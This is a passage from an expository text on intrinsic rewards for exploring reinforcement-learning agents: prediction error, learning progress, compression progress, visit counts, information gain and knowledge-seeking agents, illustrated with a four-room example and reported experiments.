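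In the four-room example, random network distillation would reward the agent for its first look at the blank wall in Room A, even though the agent had already read in the guidebook that the wall was blank, because the network has not been trained on that image. This reward is therefore about what the agent has encountered, and is closer to count-based novelty than to learning how the environment works.

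### Surprise that teaches nothing

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) refines these methods by replacing the target network's single fixed output with samples from a normal distribution. This change is meant to correct inconsistencies in the bonus and allow analysis of how it shrinks with experience. The analysis assumes that different states have independent target distributions, which, according to the paper, may not be true of similar states.

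*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for two requirements that an error reward doesn't meet by itself. A bonus should distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. It should also fade to zero once the agent understands how its surroundings behave. A bonus that never fades can keep the agent in places it already understands and draw it away from the best solution to its task.

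Viteri and colleagues show that an error reward can badly mislead even an agent that already knows how to maximise it. On their alarm machine, the agent's first observation yields 2 bits of surprise in either mode. After that, play mode yields another bit each time the display lights up in a random colour, while inspection mode yields nothing because the display stays dark. The agent already knows the random rule behind the display, so the extra bits teach it nothing. Viteri and colleagues prove that, however steeply later rewards are discounted, every policy that maximises discounted surprise chooses play mode and skips the one observation that would reveal whether the alarm will ever ring.

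A policy meets their standard of exploration if someone could use the record it collects to generate records with the same statistics as those from any other policy, whichever possible world is the real one. An agent that has inspected the machine can do this for play mode by flipping a coin. But an agent that has played can't do it for inspection, since no finite period of silence rules out a later alarm. Better training wouldn't help, because this result concerns the best policies for the reward. The result undermines the assumption that an agent that goes where it is most surprised will also learn the most.

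*Causality in the human niche* (2025) reports a view from recent cognitive science that people are motivated more by how quickly their uncertainty falls than by the uncertainty itself.

### Rewarding the fall in error

Learning progress is the difference between the average prediction error ē at some earlier time and the average error now:

r = ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

The reward is positive when predictions get better over an interval of length τ and negative when they get worse. Noise gives no reward in the long run, because its prediction error is high at both the start and the end of the interval.

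In one of Schmidhuber's designs from 1991, a second network learned to predict how much each experience would change the world model. Noise sent the model wildly varying signals, but the second network could learn that these had little effect on the model over time. Other designs directly compared a robot's recent prediction errors with its current ones. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that this comparison works only while the robot does one kind of activity.

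Suppose a robot watches a leaf in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its average error was 0.8 on the leaf and is 0 on the wall, so the formula gives it a reward of 0.8, although it has learned nothing about leaves or walls. Turning back will give it a reward of −0.8, but a robot that looks only one step ahead will prefer turning to the wall over practising a skill in which its error falls by 0.05 per attempt. Oudeyer and colleagues describe the same problem in a robot that alternates between gripping objects and interacting with others. It would concentrate on switching activities, since switching can earn more reward than improving at either one.

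The errors have to come from similar situations, and a robot that starts with an undivided stream of sensations doesn't know which situations are similar. Oudeyer and colleagues' algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, works this out as it goes along:

1. The robot stores every experience as a set of sensor readings, the action it took, and what it sensed next. At first, all experiences belong to one region.
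2. When a region contains more than a set number of experiences, the algorithm divides it in two. It chooses a sensor or motor setting and a cut-off value so that what happened next varies as little as possible within each half.
3. Each region has its own predictor, called an expert, and its own list of past errors.
4. The algorithm averages the latest errors in a region, typically about 25 of them, and compares this with the same average 15 predictions earlier. The fall is that region's learning progress.
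5. Before acting, the robot works out which region each possible action would fall in. It usually takes the action whose region has shown the most progress, and now and then takes a random one.

Once the leaf and the wall are in different regions, the robot compares its error on the wall only with earlier errors on the wall, so it gets no reward for turning from one to the other.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried the algorithm on a simulated robot with two wheels and a loudspeaker, in a room with a toy. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy after each action. Sounds in one band of frequencies made the toy move at random. Sounds in another made it jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. Sounds in a third left the toy still, so the distance depended on how the robot moved its wheels. The robot had no built-in knowledge of the bands, or even of the difference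 between sound and wheel speed.

The algorithm first separated the sounds that brought the toy to the robot from the other two bands. Its error on those sounds fell sharply, so the robot concentrated on them. A later division separated the random band, where the error stayed high, from the band where the toy stood still and the error began to fall. Once the robot could predict the easy sounds well, it moved on to the band where it had to learn the effect of its wheels. It rarely chose the random band.

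Over 100 repetitions, the robot learned this last skill about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random. The curious robot was slower at first because it was still making sounds in the easy band, while a third of the random robot's sounds fell in the useful band. A robot that always looked for the largest error did worse, since it spent its time on the unpredictable toy. In a second experiment, a Sony robot dog on a baby's play mat also started with easy activities and moved on to harder ones.

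The simulated robot had only one sensor and three motor settings, a much simpler case than learning from images. Ten years later, Pathak and colleagues wrote that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and gave this as a reason to use prediction error instead. The popularity of prediction-error rewards is therefore poor evidence that curiosity is about prediction error.

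Oudeyer and colleagues compare their reward to the drives that maintain an animal's food level or body heat, but say that it is about "the maintenance of an abstract dynamic cognitive variable", namely learning progress. The robot's own predictions have to get better before this reward can rise, whereas with hunger something outside the agent's mind has to change.

However, the formula can reward the robot without any learning. If the wind drops while the robot is watching the leaf, its prediction error falls and it receives a reward, even if its model hasn't changed. Keeping a separate list for the leaf doesn't help, because the leaf has become easier to predict. To make sure the reward measures learning, we have to compare the old and new models on the same data.

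### Rewarding shorter descriptions

At each step, Schmidhuber's theory tests the model from before the latest learning and the model from after it on the agent's entire history so far, including the newest observation. The reward is the difference in their performance. In the theory's broadest version, a model performs better if it lets the agent describe its history more briefly.

Let L(D, t) be the number of bits that the observer needs at time t to encode the data D without losing anything. Schmidhuber defines the data's subjective beauty as the negative of this length, and their interestingness as the rate at which beauty grows:

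B(D, t) = −L(D, t)

I(D, t) = ∂B(D, t)/∂t

With separate time steps, the reward is simply L under the old model minus L under the new one.

Suppose an observer has recorded 64 binary digits that go 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Before it notices the pattern, it stores them one at a time, which takes 64 bits. Then it finds it can write "repeat 01 thirty-two times". In a simple code with 16 instructions, it needs 4 bits to pick out "repeat", 2 bits for the digits 01 and 6 bits for the number of repetitions. The total is 12 bits, so the observer's reward is 52, the number of bits saved. If one of the digits had broken the pattern, the observer would have needed another 6 bits to specify its position, and the reward would have been 46.

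After the discovery, the sequence's beauty is −12, the highest this observer can reach, but the sequence is no longer interesting. A record of 64 fair coin flips will usually stay at 64 bits, so it is neither beautiful nor interesting. "Beauty" is an odd word for a short file, and the definition makes a blank page more beautiful than any painting. Schmidhuber avoids part of this problem by tying curiosity to the change in beauty, since a blank page can't be compressed any further.

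The total has to include the length of the model as well as whatever the model fails to predict. Otherwise, a model could score perfectly by storing the whole history. Schmidhuber also proposes a version that accounts for computing time, in which saving one bit counts as much as halving the time.

The agent is rewarded only for regularities that its compressor can find. The digits of π pass simple statistical tests for randomness, so an agent that only learns frequencies would make no progress in compressing them. But a short program can generate them all, and an agent that could discover it would save an enormous number of bits.

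The full theory isn't practical. An agent would have to test its models repeatedly on a lifetime of data, and no program can, in general, compute the shortest possible description of a history. Schmidhuber says that earlier systems looked only at parts of the history. They used approximations, as did the robots of Oudeyer and colleagues.

Rewarding compression also doesn't guarantee good exploration. Viteri and colleagues constructed an example with two buttons in which one of the policies that maximize total compression progress gathers less evidence than it could. Their proof applies when the description language and the compressor's background knowledge are fixed before the possible worlds are chosen. They leave open what happens if the compressor also knows which worlds are possible.

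### The three signals in the four rooms

We can compute prediction error, learning progress and compression progress for the four rooms. Prediction error is given by the surprise formula, in bits. Learning progress is how much learning from the latest observation reduces the average error the model would make in a room. Compression progress is the number of bits that this learning saves in encoding the history so far.

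We also need an agent that has the same guidebook but no memory. It keeps no record of the past, and its observations never change its model.

| Signal | Agent | A | B | C, first look | C, later looks | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction error | No memory | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Learning progress | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning progress | No memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
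| Compression progress | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compression progress | No memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent never gets a reward in Rooms A and D, because it already knows what it will see there. In Room B, each flip carries 1 bit of surprise, however many flips the agent has watched, but the agent makes no progress because it already knows that the coin is fair. Seeing the latest flip also doesn't help it compress its history, since n flips still take n bits to encode.

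The ordinary agent's first look in Room C produces 1 bit of prediction error, because the agent gave each symbol a 50% chance. The look also lowers its error on the panel from 1 bit to 0, which is 1 bit of learning progress. Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity would reward this progress later, because it can't detect a fall in error until the robot has made further predictions about the panel.

Compression progress in Room C depends on whether we count the length of the model. Under the old model, recording that the symbol is a star takes 1 bit. The new model predicts the star with certainty, so the record takes 0 bits, and progress is 1 bit if we count only the record. But the new model has to contain the fact that the symbol is a star, which takes 1 bit, so progress is 0 if we count the model as well.

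The result would be different if the agent had to discover that the panel never changes. Suppose it begins by treating every look as a coin flip and sees 64 stars in a row. Once it learns the pattern, it can compress its record from 64 bits to a handful, even counting the length of the model. Compression progress in its full form therefore rewards an agent for finding regularities, but not for learning a single fact that it couldn't have predicted from anything else. Information gain does reward the agent for learning such a fact.

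Taking away the agent's memory changes values only in Room C. Prediction error on later looks rises from 0 to 1 because the symbol surprises the agent every time, so an agent that can't learn could collect prediction-error reward from the panel forever. Learning progress on the first look falls from 1 to 0, and so does compression progress if it started at 1.

### What the agent contributes and what the world contributes

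All three signals depend on what the agent already knows. If an ordinary agent learned the symbol in Room C from a guidebook, all its entries for that room would fall to 0. Replacing the star with a circle would not change the table. None of these rewards is about the panel in the way the star critic's reward was.

Prediction error also changes when the world changes and the agent stays the same. If someone swaps two of the doors in Room D overnight, the agent will expect one place, arrive at another, and receive a large reward. By the dependence test, prediction error is about the mismatch between the model and the event, which either a strange world or a bad model can increase. This mismatch is a relation between the agent and its environment, not learning, although learning may follow. Defenders of Schmidhuber's view can keep prediction error only as a substitute that is easier to compute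 than the learning they want to reward.

Rewarding learning progress comes closer to fitting this view because the agent's predictions have to improve, but the world determines whether they can. The simulated robot used the same algorithm for every sound and made progress only in the bands where the toy followed a rule. Even a perfect learner would make no progress in predicting the coin in Room B.

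What counts as learnable also depends on the agent's equipment. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that runs into a wall and bounces off. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but it is effectively random to a robot that doesn't know the physical properties of its own body and the wall in detail. A robot rewarded for prediction error might keep running into the wall because its errors stay high, while one rewarded for progress would eventually stop because its predictions don't improve.

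Even so, robots usually measure learning progress as a change in how well the model fits the world, and the world can cause that change without any learning, as in the example of the falling wind. Compression progress doesn't have this weakness, since the old and new models have to describe the same record. Of the three, it is the most purely about the agent's own cognitive state. Schmidhuber notes that an agent can earn it by collecting new data and learning to compress them, or by finding a better way to compress the data it already has. In the second case, the agent could be sitting in the dark, working on its memories, and the reward would be the same even if the places it remembered no longer existed.

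The world still limits how much reward the agent can earn, because the record comes from the world. For any record and programming language, there is a shortest program that reproduces the record, and learning can't compress it any further. The total reward still available from the record is at most the length of its current description minus the length of the shortest one. The current length depends on what the agent knows, so a better-informed agent starts with a shorter description and has less to gain, but the shortest length doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs. Once an agent has found the shortest description it can find, it earns nothing more until it collects new data that contain some regularity.

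## The view that information gain is an interest in the environment

Information gain measures how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs about its environment. It rewards the agent for learning a single fact, such as the symbol in Room C, even where compression progress gives no reward. Some designers of agents that use information gain have concluded that these agents, unlike others, are interested in the world itself. Engineers often replace information gain with a bonus based on visit counts, which involves no beliefs, so we start with counts.

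### A record of visits

A typical count-based bonus is

r = β / √N(s)

where N(s) is the number of times the agent has visited state s, including the present visit, and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1. The square root comes from statistics: if an agent estimates an average from N trials, its margin of error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a 2008 algorithm that adds this bonus for each pair of state and action. Its designers, Strehl and Littman, could prove a limit on how far the agent falls short of the best possible behaviour.

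The bonus tracks uncertainty only if the agent starts out ignorant and learns from its visits. The count is a record of the agent's visits to a room, not a belief about the environment. Two agents can enter a room ten times each and form opposite beliefs about it, and two others can agree about everything in the room when only one has been inside. The count also isn't a fact about the environment alone, because the room is the same whether or not the agent has entered it. The record can be wrong, but only about the agent's visits. For example, an agent that has lost its count will collect the full bonus for a room it has entered a hundred times.

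This makes novelty different from surprise, although everyday speech often runs them together. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, define the novelty of a state s′ as

r = −log p(s′)

where p(s′) is roughly the share of the agent's past visits that went to that state. The surprise formula has the same form, but its p is the world model's forecast. An agent therefore needs only a memory to detect novelty, but it needs expectations to be surprised. Its first look at the blank wall in Room A is novel without being surprising. The thousandth coin flip in Room B is surprising without being novel.

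### Counting screens that never repeat

Counting is little use when states rarely recur. In a video game, one moving object can make the whole screen new. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walking robot whose state and action together take 26 numbers to describe. Dividing the range of each number into just ten intervals would require a table with 10²⁶ entries.

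Bellemare and colleagues' solution is a "pseudo-count". They use a density model, which is a program that gives every possible screen a probability based on the screens so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the agent sees it, and ρ′ the probability of the same screen after the model has trained on it once. If the model were simply counting, the screen would have made up N̂ of n̂ past observations, and then N̂ + 1 of n̂ + 1:

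ρ = N̂ / n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1) / (n̂ + 1)

Solving these equations for N̂ gives the pseudo-count:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 2/100 to 3/101, the pseudo-count is 2, as if the agent had seen the screen twice in 100 observations. If the probability jumps from 0.02 to 0.2, the pseudo-count is only 0.09, because a single example changed the model a lot and the screen must have been nearly new to it.

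The researchers tried this on *Freeway*, an Atari game in which the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Their chicken waited at the bottom for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for another 250,000, and then did both again. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with later ones. By the end, the chicken had visited its starting position about 140,000 times and the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts were much smaller than these visit counts, but the starting position still had the higher one.

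During the second wait, the pseudo-count for the top rose slightly, although the chicken wasn't going there, because the two scenes look partly alike. So a pseudo-count, unlike a count, depends on which screens the density model treats as similar as well as on the agent's history. This helped in *Freeway* because the cars were in different positions at each crossing, and with an exact count, most crossings would have registered as new.

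Bellemare and colleagues set the bonus at 0.05 / √(N̂ + 0.01) in their main experiments, so a new screen earned 0.5 and one with a pseudo-count of 1 earned about 0.05. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where most published agents had averaged close to zero points, theirs learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. One run consistently scored 6,600 points by 100 million frames, more than anyone had reported before. Random network distillation beat that score two years later. The researchers also tested the bonus with another learning algorithm on 60 Atari games. That algorithm scored less than 50% above a random player in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

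A follow-up, *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), points out that the theory requires the density model to learn more slowly over time. Real counts have this property, since the hundredth visit changes an average less than the second does.

### Measuring a change of belief

To define information gain, we need an agent with several hypotheses about its environment. Let w(ν) be the probability it gives to hypothesis ν, and let ν(e) be the probability of observation e if that hypothesis is true. The agent's overall probability for e is the weighted average

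ξ(e) = Σ w(ν) ν(e)

After observing e, the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

w(ν | e) = w(ν) ν(e) / ξ(e)

Information gain is the KL divergence that measures the move from the old beliefs to the new ones:

IG(e) = Σ w(ν | e) log₂ [w(ν | e) / w(ν)]

Suppose a misprint in the guidebook leaves the agent unsure whether the coin in Room B is fair or has two heads, with each equally likely. The agent's probability for heads on the next flip is 0.75. If the coin lands tails, it must be fair, so the agent moves from 50:50 to certainty and gains 1 bit. If it lands heads, the probability of a two-headed coin rises from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 0.08 bits. The average gain, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each result is, is 0.31 bits.

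This average equals the mutual information between the environment and the next observation:

E[IG] = I(environment; next observation) = H(observation) − H(observation | environment)

For the uncertain coin, the entropy of the next flip is 0.81 bits. If the agent knew which coin it had, the entropy would be 1 bit for the fair coin and 0 for the two-headed one, or 0.5 bits on average. Subtracting gives 0.31 bits again. This is the part of the agent's expected surprise that is information about which coin it has, and the other 0.5 bits come from chance.

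Mutual information is symmetric, so 0.31 bits is also the amount by which the agent expects its uncertainty about the coin to fall. The agent can't expect to gain more than 1 bit in total, however many times it flips the coin, because its initial uncertainty about the coin was 1 bit.

These equalities hold when the agent averages over its own predictions. Houthooft and colleagues describe the average as using the environment's true probabilities, which may give a different result if the agent's model is wrong.

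Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, instead define the gain as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The two definitions give the same value on average but can differ for a single observation. If evidence moves an agent's beliefs from 90:10 to 50:50, the divergence is 0.74 bits, but the fall in entropy is −0.53 bits because the agent has become less certain. The divergence therefore rewards an agent for finding out that it was overconfident, while the entropy version penalises it.

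### How counts limit information gain

Bellemare and colleagues proved a connection between pseudo-counts and information gain. It concerns a mixture of density models, none of which lowers the probability of a screen after training on it. For such a mixture,

IG(x) ≤ PG(x) ≤ 1 / N̂(x) and PG(x) ≤ 1 / √N̂(x)

PG is the prediction gain, log ρ′(x) − log ρ(x), which they describe as a variant of Schmidhuber's compression progress. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat (1 bit is 0.69 nats).

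The proof is short. When the models in the mixture are fixed, the prediction gain equals the information gain plus another KL divergence, between the beliefs after seeing x once and the beliefs after seeing it twice. A divergence is never negative, so the prediction gain is at least as large as the information gain. The definition of the pseudo-count also gives

1 / N̂ = (e^PG − 1) / (1 − ρ′)

The right-hand side is at least e^PG − 1, which is never less than PG. As a check, when the uncertain coin lands heads, the information gain is 0.06 nats, the prediction gain is 0.11 and 1/N̂ is 0.67.

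An agent with a bonus of 1/√N̂ therefore gets at least as much encouragement to explore as one with a bonus for information gain. But an agent can collect a large count bonus while learning very little. In the coin example, 1/√N̂ is 0.82, about 14 times the information gain.

Bellemare and colleagues see the larger bonus as an advantage. Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that no bonus smaller than a constant divided by N can guarantee near-optimal behaviour. Since the information gain from one observation is at most 1/N̂, an agent that seeks only immediate information explores too little. Bellemare and colleagues add that planning for the sum of all future information gains does lead to optimal behaviour, as Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter showed in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013).

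However, the theorem doesn't show that counting visits is learning how the environment works. A density model in this sense treats screens as independent of one another, so its hypotheses are about how often each screen appears, not which action leads to which screen. Those frequencies depend partly on where the agent chooses to go, and it could learn them perfectly without finding out what a key does. Information gain counts as an interest in the environment only if the hypotheses are about how the environment responds to actions.

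### Information gain in a neural network

VIME, which stands for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, uses hypotheses of this kind. Its world model is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Each possible setting of the network's weights is one hypothesis about how the environment works. Applying Bayes' rule to all the settings would take far too much computation, so Houthooft and colleagues approximate it:

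1. Each weight in the network has a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation, in place of a single value. Together these distributions stand for the agent's beliefs.
2. After each action, the algorithm works out how the distributions should shift to make the observed state more probable while staying close to where they were.
3. The KL divergence between the shifted and the old distributions is the approximate information gain.
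4. The algorithm divides this figure by a typical value from recent experience, multiplies it by a constant and adds it to the extrinsic reward.
5. At regular intervals, the network trains on a random sample of stored experiences.

If the mean of one weight shifts by δ and nothing else changes, the divergence is δ²/(2σ²) nats, where σ is the weight's standard deviation. A shift of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1, but 0.005 nats when σ is 1. The same shift gives the agent a larger reward if the network was more certain beforehand.

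The researchers tested VIME on simulated control tasks with very rare extrinsic rewards. A car had to escape from a valley, a cart had to swing a pole upright, and a two-legged "cheetah" had to run five units forward before getting any reward. Agents with VIME did much better than agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements, which almost never reached these goals.

Because VIME divides information gain by a typical recent value, its reward measures how informative an experience is relative to recent ones, not how much information the agent gained. True information gain fades as the agent learns, but an ordinary step in VIME earns about the same reward early and late in training. The neural network's weights also represent hypotheses about the world poorly, because many different settings can produce the same predictions. The agent's "beliefs" can therefore change while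 its expectations stay the same.

Houthooft and colleagues also connect their reward to compression progress. If the approximate beliefs match the exact ones, and description length includes the bits needed to encode the weights, compression progress equals the same KL divergence with the old and new beliefs swapped. The two versions performed about equally well in their experiments, because they are nearly identical for small changes in belief. They differ greatly for large changes, such as the first look at the panel in Room C. Information gain there is 1 bit, but the swapped divergence is infinite, because a symbol that had a probability of 50% under the old beliefs has a probability of zero under the new ones.

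### Agents with no aim but knowledge

VIME adds information gain to an extrinsic reward, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent has information gain as its only goal. The idea developed from AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run in full. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, gives more weight to shorter programs, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) objected that AIXI isn't fully autonomous and proposed an agent that needs no teacher because its only goal is to explore its world as well as possible.

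Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give this agent a simple utility function. Let h be the history of its actions and observations, and let ρ(q) be the weight it initially gives to program q as a description of the environment. A program is consistent with h if it would have produced the same observations in response to the same actions. The utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h), where ρ(h) = Σ ρ(q) over all programs q consistent with h

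Suppose there are four possible environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The utility starts at −1 because all four are still possible. An observation that rules out the first raises it to −1/2. If the last environment is the real one, the agent can eventually rule out the other three and reach −1/8, but no higher, because the real environment is always consistent with what the agent has seen. The agent chooses actions by considering only its utility a fixed number of steps ahead, so it will accept an uninformative stretch that leads to more knowledge by then.

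Ring and Orseau argue that this agent is "interested in every part of its environment", while agents that seek reward, a fixed goal or correct predictions care only about "some inner value". The formula contains only the agent's initial weights and history, but the initial weights never change, so the agent can't raise its utility by changing its mind. It has to observe something that rules out an environment it had considered possible, and the real environment determines whether it does. The other three types of agent could be satisfied by arranging their own inputs with a device that Ring and Orseau call a delusion box.

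The argument shows convincingly that the agent needs contact with the world, but not that it cares what the world is like. In Room C, finding either a star or a circle raises the utility from −1 to −1/2. The agent's interest in the panel is like that of a historian who wants to know who won a battle but didn't want either side to win. Hunger depends more on what the world is like, since wax berries don't relieve it.

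### When noise passes for knowledge

Ring and Orseau's agent assumes that every possible environment is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same observations. A coin's future flips are then already fixed, and each possible sequence of flips belongs to a different environment. Each flip rules out half of the remaining sequences. The agent would stay in Room B forever and, given its assumption, would be right to think it was learning which environment it was in.

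The result is harder to defend if "the coin is fair" can be a single hypothesis. The agent in Room B already believes this hypothesis, and no flip gives it reason to change its mind. Yet the probability of its history halves with every flip, so its utility keeps rising.

Aslanides and colleagues describe two versions of the agent that have this problem. The Square agent has utility −ξ(h), and the Shannon agent has utility −log ξ(h), where ξ(h) is the probability that the agent's mixture of hypotheses gives to its history. After n flips of a fair coin, −log₂ ξ(h) is n bits, so the Shannon agent can keep getting reward without limit. Both agents get reward from improbable observations, whether the improbability comes from ignorance or chance. In deterministic environments it always comes from ignorance, so the agents work as intended.

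Even then, problems can arise if an environment might stop producing observations. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example with two possible environments. One action would reveal which environment is real, but the entropy-seeking agent values it at 0.432 and values an action that reveals nothing at 0.5, so it chooses the uninformative action.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter solved the problem of noise by using information gain as the utility. Their Kullback-Leibler knowledge-seeking agent (KL-KSA) counts only changes in its beliefs about which hypothesis is true. For the uncertain coin, the Shannon agent expects 0.81 bits from the next flip and KL-KSA expects 0.31. Once both agents know that the coin is fair, the Shannon agent gets 1 bit per flip and KL-KSA gets nothing.

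Orseau and colleagues proved that KL-KSA doesn't treat noise as information and that it avoids inescapable traps. Avoiding traps makes sense because a trapped agent can no longer learn what it could have learned elsewhere. They also proved that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. This strongly supports the view that information gain is an interest in the environment, because the agent learns how the world would respond, not only what has happened to it.

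*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) writes the same goal as the mutual information between the environment and a series of future sensor readings, given the agent's planned actions. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents learn their environment more effectively than AIXI because they concentrate on exploring.

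A reward-seeking agent can also use information gain to explore. Aslanides and colleagues describe an algorithm called BayesExp, in which the agent normally pursues extrinsic reward but behaves like KL-KSA for a while whenever it expects to gain more than a certain amount of information. For this agent, information is only a means to reward, although the formula for information gain is the same as KL-KSA's.

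### Knowledge-seekers in a maze

The theorems concern ideal agents, so Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, built approximate versions that run in a web browser. The agents explored a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. One tile had a dispenser that gave the agent a reward with a probability of 0.75 at each step. The agents could see only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles was a wall.

In an experiment called "Hooked on noise", the Square and Shannon agents became stuck on a source of noise and stopped exploring, while the KL agent explored normally. In the main maze, Aslanides tested the agents with two world models, one that left them uncertain only about where the dispenser was, and another that knew much less and had to learn about each tile separately. Aslanides reports a "remarkable difference" between the KL agent and the other two with the second model. In the run shown in the thesis, the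 KL agent had visited every tile it could reach well before step 200, but it kept exploring because it was still uncertain exactly how likely each tile was to be a dispenser.

With the first model, the Square and Shannon agents collected considerably more reward than an agent designed to maximise reward. Aslanides had no good explanation for this. The dispenser's random rewards may partly explain it, since they are the only source of chance in the maze, and an agent attracted to noise would stay at the dispenser and collect reward by accident. But this doesn't explain why the reward-seeking agent did so badly. High reward in this kind of maze is therefore poor evidence that an agent has learned about the maze.

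### Counts and information gain in the four rooms

For the four rooms, we can use a count bonus of 1/√N and measure information gain in bits. The agent has its original guidebook, so it knows the coin in Room B is fair. The table again includes an agent with no memory.

| Signal | Agent | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count bonus, first visit | Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Count bonus, 100th visit | Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
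| Count bonus, every visit | No memory | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Information gain, first visit | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Information gain, later visits | Ordinary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Information gain, every visit | No memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The count bonus is the same for all four rooms because it depends only on how often the agent has visited each one. This assumes that the agent counts visits to rooms. If it counted each combination of room and action, it would earn 1 the first time it used each door in Room D. Information gain rewards only the first look in Room C, the only time the agent learns something.

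If an agent loses its memory, the count bonus becomes permanent but the information gain disappears. With a pseudo-count instead of a real count, the bonus would be 0, because a density model that never learns keeps ρ′ equal to ρ, which makes the pseudo-count infinite.

Information gain in Room C, like the learning critic's reward, disappears if someone tells the agent the symbol in advance. It also disappears if someone covers the panel, whereas neither change affects the count bonus. By the dependence test, information gain is therefore about a relation in which the environment supplies evidence on a question the agent hasn't settled.

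Still, the formula for information gain only compares the agent's beliefs before and after an observation, and has no term for whether the new beliefs are true. It also can't reward the agent for discovering something that none of its hypotheses allows for. Orseau and colleagues avoid this problem by including every computable environment among the agent's hypotheses, but a real agent has a more limited set.

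### Novelty, surprise and information gain in larger worlds

In Gruaz and colleagues' simulations, agents explored mazes of 100 states, made up of corridors and four rooms with 16 states each. In "neutral" mazes, the rooms had no special features. "Sink" mazes had a room with 50 extra one-way routes leading into it, so agents kept ending up there. "Source" mazes had a room with 50 extra routes leading out, and "stochastic" mazes had a room where moves sometimes took the agent to a random neighbouring state. "Mixed" mazes had one room of each kind. The agents learned a world model, planned with it and remembered everything. For each maze type, the researchers ran the agents for 2,000 steps in 50 mazes.

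They judged the agents by how many states they discovered, how accurate their world models became and how evenly they spread their visits across states. They defined information gain as the divergence between the agent's old and new predictions of the next state, which is simpler to compute than a change in beliefs about whole environments.

In neutral mazes, agents seeking novelty, surprise or information gain discovered states at about the same rate. In sink mazes, novelty-seekers discovered states fastest because they avoided familiar places, while the other two kept trying untested actions that dropped them back into the sink. In source mazes, novelty-seekers learned less accurate models than the others, because an agent had to return to the source room many times to learn where all its exits led, and novelty-seekers were reluctant to go back. In stochastic mazes, surprise-seekers tended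 to stay in the random room even after they had learned enough about it.

Novelty-seekers were among the best agents at discovering states when the maze's corridors formed a single line, but among the worst when they branched like a tree, because they often missed parallel branches. An earlier experiment found that novelty was the main drive of human exploration, but its environment was much like the single line, so Gruaz and colleagues suggest repeating it in a branching environment.

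The researchers then varied the number of rooms, their size and the amount of branching to produce 135 classes of maze. Overall, information gain was the best reward for discovering states and building an accurate model, and novelty was the best for spreading visits evenly. Agents that sought a weighted combination of the two came close to the best performance on all three measures. Each reward helped most with the quantity it tracks, which is the agent's beliefs for information gain and its visit counts for novelty. But the agents' perfect memory and efficient planning may have made both rewards look better than they would in a more limited learner.

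The researchers also calculated all the rewards for an agent that moved at random through mixed mazes. While the agent was still learning, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87, because both were high for unfamiliar actions and low for well-known, predictable ones. So if an experiment found that a person's curiosity rose and fell with surprise, the person could easily be responding to information gain.

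The two rewards lead to different behaviour once the agent has learned how the maze works. Over 10,000 steps in mixed mazes, surprise-seekers came to spend much of their time in the stochastic room, while novelty-seekers kept visiting all the states about equally. Information-seekers drifted towards choosing actions at random, since they had nothing left to learn from any action. In another test, the researchers placed an extrinsic reward somewhere in the maze after 2,000 steps. When they told the agents where it was, information-seekers did best at reaching it because their models were accurate. When they didn't, novelty-seekers found it soonest because they were still visiting all the states.

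## The view that empowerment measures what the environment allows

Empowerment can keep rewarding an agent that has nothing left to learn, because it measures how much the agent could do from its current state.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, introduced the measure after noticing that much of what organisms seek gives them more options. Sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places, status gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money lets a person do more. Othello players made a breakthrough when they learned to value "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

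Counting moves isn't always enough, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have several possible results. Klyubin and his colleagues therefore treated actions as messages that the agent sends through the environment to its own sensors, and measured how much information could get through.

### A channel from actions to sensors

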